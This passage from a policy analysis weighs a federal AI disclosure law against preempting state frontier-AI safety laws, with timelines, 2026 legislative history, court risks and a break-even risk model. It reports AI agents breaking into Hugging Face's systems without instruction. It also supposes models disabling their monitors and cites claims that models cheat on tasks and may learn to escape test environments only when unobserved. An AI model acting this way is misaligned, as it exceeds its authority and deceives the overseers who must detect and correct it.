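| A duty to report, and officials who can halt a model | 3 months | In time | In time | In time |

The reporting deadline cuts the total from 29 months to 27. Lawmaking and compliance take 24 of those, and a disclosure-only law shortens neither. If the three gaps were equally likely, a duty to report would leave enough time in one case out of three, the same as having no duty. Adding the power to write rules would raise that to two out of three.

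With a 24-month gap and a duty to report, the new rules would arrive only three months late. For them to arrive in time, Congress would have to pass its law in less than nine months instead of twelve. Companies might also comply early, as many food manufacturers did when they changed their recipes before the trans fat ban.

Disclosure could give lawmakers more time by revealing the first warning sign sooner. Suppose a model starts disabling its monitors during internal use a year before any model does something the public would notice. If the developer has to report this, the 24-month gap becomes 36 months, which is enough time to pass a new law. This benefit depends on how the law defines an incident. California's definition generally requires an injury before a loss of control counts. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text dropped that requirement, so losing control of a frontier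 model would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt.

### How quickly the government acted in 2026

Washington responded to two sets of warnings in 2026, which makes it possible to compare these guesses with real delays.

| Warning | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos, April | Executive order, 2 June | One to two months |
| The same | Export controls on Fable 5, 12 June | Six to eleven weeks |
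| Hugging Face announces the break-in, 16 July | FRONTIER Act introduced, 23 July | 7 days |
| The same | Press report of a Senate plan for a duty of care, 11 September | 57 days |
| The same | Senate talks at a standstill, 29 September | 75 days |
| The same | Draft text of the SAFE AI Act, 2 December | 139 days |
| The same | Federal safety statute | None by early December |

The executive branch acted quickly, but its first step was weak. President Trump was due to sign a stronger order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The final version cut the period for government review of a new model from 90 days to 30 and created no new mandatory regulation (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies until 1 August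 to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Even so, Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

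Ten days after the administration signed this voluntary order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

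These actions show that the government can act within even a six-month gap if it already has a power it can use. They also support publication, because Anthropic had described a dangerous ability before the model caused any known disaster, and federal policy changed within weeks. But the power was poorly suited to the task, because a rule about nationality forced a company to withdraw a product from American customers without a prior hearing.

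Congress was much slower. The FRONTIER Act appeared a week after Hugging Face's announcement only because its sponsors had been working on it since the spring. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute, quoted in a release reproduced by Capitol Releases, considered seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill fast for Congress on any subject. The House then sent the bill to two committees, and it was still pending in September.

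In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, negotiated a separate bill. Stan (2026) summarised its reported terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Another option, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

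The talks lost momentum within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, with concerns from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. The negotiators also disagreed about who should test the models. By 16 September, the chance of passing anything before the November elections was almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

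Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also tried to pass a smaller proposal that would have given the government 45 days of access to advanced models, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

In early December, California's SB 53 was still the only US statute in force that dealt specifically with catastrophic risk from frontier models. The federal government had a voluntary framework, a White House request for outside auditors by the end of the year, and older powers such as export controls. This was nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, so twelve months may be too low an estimate of how long lawmaking takes.

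### Whether warning shots change politics

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. In the 1990s Thomas Birkland compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that such events drew attention to a problem, but the response depended on whether organised groups were ready to press for change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists response to a crisis as one reason Congress acts on new technologies.

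The AI warnings of 2026 attracted attention. Before April the administration had dismissed national-security concerns about AI, but by the summer, according to Bullock, senior officials had considered requiring a licence before a company could deploy a frontier model. In September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, senators who rarely vote together, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in arguing for legislation and noted that a person who had done the same thing would have committed a felony. By December the leading bills in Congress were much stronger than the June draft, though the Democrats' election victory also contributed to the change.

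The attention didn't lead to agreement on what to fix. The summer's incidents involved agents that broke into computer systems without being told to, but Cruz said the Senate talks were about biological and nuclear threats. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that there was still no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

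A warning shot might also never come. The first model able to cause a catastrophe might do so before a weaker one has caused a smaller disaster, especially if abilities improve quickly. Someone planning an attack with a pathogen has good reason to avoid a visible rehearsal. Waiting for a warning shot would leave the public unprotected in these cases.

Other warnings are easy to misread. OpenAI and METR explained the Hugging Face attack differently even after studying the same agents. The volume of incidents makes warnings even harder to interpret. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Suppose 20 of 20,000 reports describe early forms of something catastrophic. An office that can examine only 200 reports, chosen at random, has about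 an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Staff who could tell which reports to read first would improve those odds, but faster reporting wouldn't.

Officials can understand a warning and still underestimate how fast the danger is growing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of epidemiologists who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because it was less common than flu. It was less common then, but infections were growing so rapidly that the current number was a poor guide to the number a month later. An official who sees that this year's agents did modest damage could make the same mistake.

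Public alarm can also lead to bad policy. Anton Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* argued that as AI becomes a bigger political issue, both the safety movement and its opponents in industry will lose influence over the outcome. It therefore favoured an early deal that traded broad preemption of state AI laws for narrow federal safety measures on frontier models. This is one of the better arguments for accepting preemption, because it doesn't assume that the states are doing a bad job. So far events have gone the other way, since people who refused the June terms were offered bills with stronger safety provisions and no preemption six months later. Leicht could still be right about the longer term, because none of those bills has passed and a larger public fight about AI might focus on jobs or data centres instead of catastrophes.

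### Misbehaviour that may become harder to see

Parshall gives a different reason to act on warnings soon. Today's models often cheat on tasks, hide it badly and act as if being caught doesn't matter much. Parshall thinks this reflects how companies currently train them and may not last. Developers can train away only the misbehaviour they detect, so what remains tends to be the misbehaviour they missed. A model trained not to escape from its test environment might stop trying, or it might learn to try only when nobody is watching.

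If a company reports 80 escapes one year and 10 the next, its models may be attempting far fewer, or its staff may be catching a much smaller share of them. An official who had only the counts could not tell which had happened, and would probably conclude that the problem was going away.

If Parshall is right, records from the next year or two will be more useful than later ones, because researchers could use them to learn what misbehaviour looks like while it is still obvious. That is a good reason to start broad incident reporting quickly, even if officials have no power to act on the reports yet. It also supports a duty to report every loss of control much more than one that applies only after an injury. Delays in starting would mean losing some of the most useful records. Under the July text, officials would have had 180 days just to set up the system for receiving reports. The U.S. House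 of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate bill from June, would also have allowed 180 days to decide which models and companies it covered.

The argument is a weaker case for a new federal law if the states can collect the same records. California could widen its definition without Congress, as the governor's office proposed in November. Better monitoring may also keep up with quieter models, which would make the present less of a special opportunity.

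### Building expertise before a crisis

Bullock supports a federal law more for the expertise officials would gain by using the documents than for the documents themselves. Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious national-security effects within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government will probably have to intervene heavily, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to do so well. Officials can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months, so they should start now. Bullock credits Leicht with pointing out how important this is, and adds that state laws don't make a federal law redundant, because they don't train federal staff.

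The action against Fable 5 fits the argument. Bullock says the government was apparently caught by surprise and responded heavy-handedly, using powers not designed for AI. A team that had been testing Anthropic's models for a year might have proposed a narrower fix, or known sooner whether the problem justified any restriction.

Hiring experts during a crisis would be too slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that days matter in an emergency, while federal hiring typically takes months. It also questions whether the government could permanently employ hundreds of specialists at close to industry salaries, and notes that the people with the most current knowledge usually work at AI companies. It therefore recommends ways to bring outside experts into government at short notice, alongside a permanent staff. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly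 found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up".

Winter and Bullock favor building expertise early over writing detailed rules too soon. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law about home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Because nobody knows what the most dangerous AI systems will look like, they want the government to gather information, hire experts and obtain flexible powers, and to regulate heavily only if the need becomes clear. They would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money because so much is at stake. They warn that if officials wait for unmistakable evidence before building this capacity, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

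Expert staff wouldn't save much time without the power to act on a warning. If better staff cut the time needed to understand a warning from three months to two weeks, the 27-month total would fall to about 24 and a half months, still slightly too long for a 24-month gap. If the government already had the power to halt a model, the same staff would cut the total from three months to under three weeks. Winter and Bullock include flexible powers in their proposal for this reason, but a disclosure-only law would omit those powers.

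Whether such a law would build expertise depends on what it required federal officials to do. An office's staff would become more skilled with each case if they had to read incident reports, question developers and test models, but no federal employee would need to learn anything if companies only had to post documents on their own websites. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and moved it out of the standards agency that houses it. The July text gave most of the work to a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the text provides for that office. Developers' registration fees were meant to cover only the cost of registration.

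Political leaders can also ignore a capable office. Bullock acknowledges that Lutnick, whose department would have run the scheme, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, but still thinks it would help to have the legal structure ready for when leaders take the risk more seriously.

Federal expertise is probably the best reason to expect a federal disclosure law to add something to the state laws. It is a much weaker reason to preempt those laws, because federal staff can read reports, test models and prepare for emergencies while California and New York keep their own rules. Congress could also pay for that staff without passing a disclosure law.

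### Fast progress inside companies

Forecasts suggest the slower routes to regulation could take too long. Bullock's two-year possibility, counted from July 2026, falls in mid-2028. If Congress had enacted the July text on 1 February 2027 and officials had used all the time allowed, the incident-reporting system would have opened at the end of July 2027, and frameworks and audits would have been due in February 2028. The largest developers would have had until at least the end of July 2028 to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The first yearly report to Congress was due on 1 January 2028 and would have covered at most about five months of mandatory incident reports.

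A forecast of when very powerful AI will arrive doesn't determine how much warning there will be. Such systems could arrive in 2035 after eight years of increasingly serious incidents or after a sudden six-month advance. So people who expect a late arrival still have a reason to want emergency powers in place, unless they are also confident that progress will be gradual.

The most likely cause of a sudden advance is AI that helps build better AI. Engineers at some leading companies already report that current models write most of the code used to create the next ones, according to Winter and Bullock, who think this could soon lead to dramatic improvements. METR also thinks Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

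In this situation, the most important models would be the ones that companies use internally. A company with a model that is much better at research than its competitors' models may prefer to keep it private instead of selling access, so the models available to the public could be several steps behind the one doing the research. Model reports wouldn't help, because companies have to produce them only for models they release.

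Summaries of the risk from internal use are meant to cover this gap, but by default they are due every three months. If AI made research four times faster, three months would bring a year's worth of progress at the old speed, and a summary could describe a model that the company had already replaced. Officials would get earlier warnings if companies had to notify them within days whenever an internal model crossed a danger threshold. But officials could act on those warnings in time only if they already had the power to restrict internal use, which the July text's emergency orders would have given them.

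## What states would enact if they kept their authority

With Congress moving slowly, the first binding safety rules for frontier AI might come from a state. A federal ceiling would rule that out, and how much that matters depends on what states would otherwise have passed. Since 2024, legislators in California and New York have voted for more than disclosure, but neither state has a law that forbids releasing a dangerous model.

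### Two mandates that governors removed

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down quickly and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit, according to Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A first fine for a model trained with $1 billion of computing could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

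Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems (News From The States). OpenAI's leaders had opposed it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, notes that eight California members of Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill. Industry insiders lobbied on both sides. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego quoted by KQED, said that few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and that a veto may have looked safer.

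Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The definition did not require an injury. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because its duty of reasonable care would have let a developer decide what care required until a court disagreed.

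Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, kept publication and incident reporting but dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the audits. It passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest duty in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to test whether a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate). *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) notes that it would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amendments. The amended law has no release ban, and Bullock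 considers its transparency provisions "substantially identical" to California's.

In both states, the governor, rather than the legislature, was the obstacle to a mandate. A count of enacted laws therefore understates what state legislators are willing to support. The gap may be small, because legislators can vote more boldly when they expect a governor to soften the bill.

### Audits in Illinois and retreats elsewhere

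Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Levi and colleagues note that the framework publication and audit requirements both begin in 2028. Each developer must publish a redacted copy of its audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law firm Cooley interprets the audit as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The bill met surprisingly little opposition, with only five senators and no House members voting against it (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The industry group TechNet worried that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.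 Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, wants a later law to have outsiders judge whether a model is ready for release.

Other states' attempts to go beyond disclosure mostly ended in weaker laws or none. The table includes a few bills about discrimination because they show how much pressure state legislators could withstand.

| State and bill | What it proposed | Outcome |
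|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Transparency duties for frontier developers, with fines of up to $3 million | Stalled after White House opposition |
| Virginia SB 384 | State licences for independent verifiers | Passed as a study of the idea |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Rules for frontier developers, chatbots and young users | Enacted, after broader bills had failed twice |
| New York S 1169 | Independent audits of high-risk systems, aimed at discrimination | Passed the Senate and went to the Assembly in June |
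| Colorado SB 26-189 | Narrower disclosures in place of a 2024 law against discrimination by AI | Enacted |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors | Enacted |

According to FPF, Virginia's legislators turned SB 384 into an instruction for a joint commission to study verification. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a second Virginia law, HB 797, also avoided regulating high-risk systems directly. Utah's bill was fairly mild. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that its fines would have applied when violations caused harm or a system operated outside defined limits. White House pressure still stopped the bill in a state with a Republican government, while Illinois passed a stricter law over the administration's objections. So the administration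 can block some state laws without a preemption statute, but probably not in the states producing most of the relevant legislation.

Colorado is the clearest case of retreat. Its 2024 law required developers and large users of AI to take reasonable steps against discrimination and to assess risks regularly. In Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), a sponsor blamed lobbying for the law's replacement. Sponsors tend to blame defeats on lobbying, but the law's design also mattered. It applied to many businesses that used AI for decisions about people, so businesses across much of the state's economy had a reason to object. A frontier safety mandate would directly affect only a handful of companies, which are rich but would have fewer allies.

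### Are states moving from disclosure to mandates?

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins offered the best evidence that little would be lost through preemption. They found that most state AI laws dealt with particular uses, such as faked sexual images or political advertising. Of the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, only Colorado's placed extensive duties on developers. The few bills about frontier models "largely focus on transparency, not substantive requirements". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly observes that the strictest proposals failed and the moderate ones became law.

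Bullock expects that pattern to end. In Bullock's view, the three existing frontier laws were meant as foundations, and as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny, states will pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Because federal laws are much harder to pass than state laws, preempting the states now could keep a 2026 framework in force long after it becomes inadequate.

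Both readings can be right, because one describes past laws and the other predicts future ones. Later events favour Bullock's. In September 2026 Newsom, the Governor of California, revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, including its shutdown requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Two months later, he published recommendations that resemble SB 1047 more than SB 53. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to design its own successors.

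The state would hold the power to impose a cap in reserve. The report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." *Newsom* (2026), published on the campaign site AI Special Session, quotes that line and disagrees with it. The campaign wants Newsom to call a special session before he leaves office in January.

None of this is law yet. By 1 December four legislators had drafted bills from the recommendations, and Newsom was planning an executive order to let agencies prepare for them, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Newsom thought the bills could pass within a few months, but the decision to sign them may fall to the next governor, and governors removed the last two mandates.

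The politics of AI regulation in California have changed since the 2024 veto. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills after a hearing in October. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, also cites a letter in which Anthropic told Newsom that courts should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks. OpenAI, which had fought both SB 1047 and SB 53, asked for compulsory monitoring during development. These companies could still fight a bill that contains ideas they support in general, but a governor deciding whether to sign it would no longer face united opposition from the leading developers.

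Public opinion is a weaker guide to what states would enact. Polls repeatedly show bipartisan support for AI regulation even if it slows development, according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. That support doesn't show how many people would vote against a governor for vetoing a bill. The attack on Hugging Face probably mattered more, because it gave legislators a specific example of a failure that the existing law had missed. Its influence could fade before the new session produces a bill, or another incident could renew it.

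States are therefore moving towards mandates, although Illinois's audit is the only requirement beyond disclosure that frontier developers will face. There seems to be a better-than-even chance that California or another large state will enact a substantive safety duty by the end of 2029.

One state might be enough to affect the whole market. Illinois legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market, Dougherty reported. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' matching laws already amount to a national standard, since developers will offer the same models everywhere. The argument is strongest for frameworks and tests, because a company prepares those once. If one state banned a model's release, the developer could withhold it there and sell it in the other 49.

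### Challenges under the commerce clause

A state mandate would reduce risk only if it survived in court. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a burden is unconstitutional if it is clearly excessive compared with the law's local benefits.

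A 2023 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for developers to argue that a California safety standard would in practice control what people in Texas can use. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California would have a better case for an AI law in one respect, because many leading developers are based in the state and it can regulate what they do there. A proposed ballot measure took this approach and called for a commission with authority over companies that do substantial AI research and development in California (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

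A mandate to stop running a dangerous model in a San Francisco data centre would be easier to defend than one to withdraw it from customers nationwide. A company could escape the local mandate by moving its research elsewhere, but this would be slow and expensive, and many of its staff might refuse to go.

The constitutional test is also more favorable to states than the preemption standard the White House proposed in March 2026. Just Security points out that *Pike* weighs the burden on interstate commerce against the state's interests. The White House wanted Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI, and its standard did not weigh those burdens against the state's interests. A state law that prevented a catastrophe but slowed the use of AI might survive *Pike* but be preempted under the White House standard.

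### Free speech and the litigation task force

The First Amendment protects people and companies from some government orders to speak. Since *Zauderer* in 1985, courts have usually let governments require advertisers to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. Governments need a stronger justification to compel other statements. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

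A developer could use that decision to challenge a duty to publish a safety framework. A framework contains facts, such as which tests the company runs, but it must also include the company's views on which dangers count as catastrophic and how much risk is acceptable. The state could reply that companies have long had to describe risks to investors, and that a model's ability to help make a pathogen is a safety matter, not a political one. The outcome is hard to predict.

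A substantive mandate would be less exposed to this First Amendment objection because it regulates what a company does. A rule against releasing a model without a certain safeguard doesn't make the developer say anything. Developers might claim that the model is itself a form of expression, but a government can usually justify a rule aimed at physical danger more easily than one aimed at opinions. A federal disclosure law would face as much First Amendment risk as a state one.

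The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes the effort's first success. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its discrimination law on 9 April. Two weeks later the department joined the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked the law three days after that. This is weak evidence about how a frontier safety law would fare, because the state agreed to the pause before any contested ruling and its legislators later replaced the law.

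Jung, who works for the think tank TechFreedom, thinks lawsuits alone can't stop state regulation. They can challenge only one law at a time, and the challenger has to prove each law unconstitutional. The department also relied on a private company to bring the Colorado case and would have a harder time suing alone. As of June, other parts of the administration's campaign had stalled. The Commerce Department had not published its list of objectionable state laws, and without that list the Federal Communications Commission could not begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would override state laws.

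Lawsuits could still delay a state law that courts eventually uphold. Delay is particularly damaging here because a mandate held up for two years by an appeal might apply to models that companies no longer use.

### Whether a state could run a strong law

A mandate that survives in court can still fail in practice. Bullock, who has doubts about New York's financial regulator, also thinks Illinois could not design and run a complicated audit programme for companies in other states. California's experience supports some of this scepticism, because its emergency office was slow to write procedures for responding to incident reports.

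A baseline safety standard would require officials to do much more than receive reports. They would have to choose tests, decide which results are acceptable, and revise both as models improved. They would also need to act quickly in an emergency without shutting down a safe model that hospitals or businesses depend on.

States can reduce the problem in some ways. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois can charge its administrative costs to the large developers. A small state budget therefore need not limit the programme. California could rely partly on the verifiers covered by SB 813. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly at an earlier stage of that bill described a new state commission that would publish standards and procedures. But unless the state controlled who chose and paid the outside verifiers, they would have the same conflicts of interest that made Gujarat's pollution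 audits unreliable.

Because states have limited capacity, a state mandate would likely achieve less than an equally strong federal one. But that is a poor reason to accept a disclosure-only federal law instead, because such a law would give federal experts no safety standard to enforce.

### If courts struck the duties and kept the preemption

Giving up state authority in exchange for federal disclosure rules carries a legal risk that falls almost entirely on the public. If Congress required developers to publish frameworks and model reports and preempted state safety laws, a developer could challenge the publication duties as unconstitutional compelled speech. If a court agreed and struck down only those duties, the developer would no longer have to publish anything under federal law, and the states still couldn't regulate it.

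This is a question of severability, or whether the rest of a statute can stand when a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually remove as little as possible. They ask whether the remainder can work by itself and whether Congress would have wanted it without the missing part. A clause declaring the parts separable makes the rest more likely to survive.

Opponents of preemption would have a good argument that it cannot be severed from the federal rules. The Senate voted 99-1 in 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws that offered no federal rules in exchange, so it is hard to believe that Congress would have wanted preemption alone. But judges look mainly at the text of a statute, and a standard severability clause could outweigh that legislative history.

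Another protection comes from a Supreme Court rule that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe. Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. If a court struck down every federal duty, the preemption clause might therefore fall too.

That protection has two weaknesses. First, in *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 case that set out the rule, the Court explained that a clause barring states from regulating airline fares was valid because it effectively gave airlines a right to be free of such regulation. Developers could describe an AI preemption clause in the same way. Second, a court might strike only some of the duties. If it struck the public frameworks and model reports but upheld confidential incident reporting, preemption would probably survive because a federal scheme would still exist, even though only one of the three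 promised disclosures would remain.

Courts could also suspend the duties long before deciding the case. Colorado's law lasted less than three weeks after xAI sued. If a judge suspended the federal duties that quickly, state laws could remain unenforceable through years of appeals.

Congress could prevent this by making preemption conditional. State laws would become enforceable again whenever a court suspended or struck down any of the federal duties, and would stay enforceable until those duties were restored. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) used the same idea in reverse. Its rules for frontier developers would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping ones. A conditional clause would not burden developers who intended to comply, so their reaction to it in negotiations could help show whether they did.

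### A break-even calculation

How likely a state mandate must be before the exchange becomes a bad one depends on how the two laws compare. A simple model needs five quantities. The exchange loses if

p × m × s × t > f

where p is the chance that states would enact a mandate, m is how much it would cut catastrophic risk while in force, s is the chance that it survives in court, t is the share of the period in which it is in force, and f is the cut in risk from the federal law beyond what existing state duties achieve.

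Suppose the federal law cuts risk by a relative 2 percent, so that a 10 percent risk over the period would fall to 9.8 percent. Suppose also that a state mandate would cut risk by 15 percent while in force, has a 0.6 probability of surviving, and would be in force for half the period. Once enacted, it would cut risk by 15 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 4.5 percent, on average. The break-even chance of states passing such a mandate is 2 divided by 4.5, or about 44 percent. If the actual chance is higher, giving up state authority in exchange for the federal law increases risk overall.

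These numbers are all invented, but the break-even chance depends only on the ratio between the two risk reductions. It would be the same if the federal law cut risk by 0.2 percent and the mandate by 1.5 percent.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Its figures for time in force are based on a three-year preemption period beginning on 1 February 2027 and a mandate signed around 1 October of that year. If the mandate took effect three months after signing, as SB 53 did, it would be in force for 25 of the 36 months. If it took effect after 18 months, roughly the delay before Illinois's audits, it would be in force for 10.

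| Change to the starting case | Average value of a mandate, once enacted | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 44% |
| Federal law adds 1% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Federal law adds 5% | 4.5% | None: the exchange wins even if a mandate is certain |
| Mandate cuts risk by 5% | 1.5% | None: the exchange wins even if a mandate is certain |
| Mandate cuts risk by 30% | 9% | 22% |
| Mandate has a 0.3 chance of surviving | 2.25% | 89% |
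| Mandate has a 0.9 chance of surviving | 6.75% | 30% |
| Mandate in force for 10 of 36 months | 2.5% | 80% |
| Mandate in force for 25 of 36 months | 6.25% | 32% |
| One-in-four chance that courts strike the federal duties but keep preemption | 4.5% | 33% |

A supporter could plausibly justify the exchange by arguing either that state officials would run a mandate so badly that it cut risk by only 5 percent, or that the mandate would face long delays in court. An opponent can point out that a federal law repeating California's duties might add less than 2 percent, and that losing Illinois's audits should count against it. If those audits cut risk by 1 percent, losing them would halve the net federal benefit and lower the break-even chance to 22 percent.

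If the chance of a state mandate is 60 percent, which fits the trend in California, the loss from preemption is 2.7 percent and the gain from federal disclosure is 2 percent, based on the starting numbers. Accepting preemption in exchange for federal disclosure would therefore be a net loss, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

The model leaves out what Congress might do later. If there were a one-in-three chance that Congress would soon pass an equally strong mandate regardless of what states did, a state mandate would add a third less benefit, and the break-even chance would rise to 67 percent. But state laws have often pushed Congress to act, so removing them could make a federal mandate less likely.

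Congress also has reason to wait before preempting state AI laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins show that it can move quickly against a state that goes too far, as it did with Vermont's food-labelling law. If California passed a harmful or unworkable AI mandate, Congress could still preempt it. Reversing a preemption clause is harder, as the history of cigarette advertising suggests.

A narrower clause would change the calculation more than any of the adjustments in the table. Bullock would accept federal disclosure, reporting and audit rules that replaced only state rules of the same kinds. A disclosure-only law would then replace state disclosure duties but leave Illinois's audits and any future mandate alone, and the whole left side of the inequality would disappear. The drafting would have to be precise, because courts look at what a state law does and not just at its wording. Bullock cites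 a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

In 1967, Congress compromised on car emissions by overriding other states' rules but allowing California, which had regulated first, to seek a waiver for its own. Carmakers came to accept two standards, though they would not have accepted more. The same arrangement for AI would preserve the authority of the state most likely to pass a mandate and spare developers from having to follow fifty different laws. But an administration hostile to state AI laws could refuse to grant the waiver.
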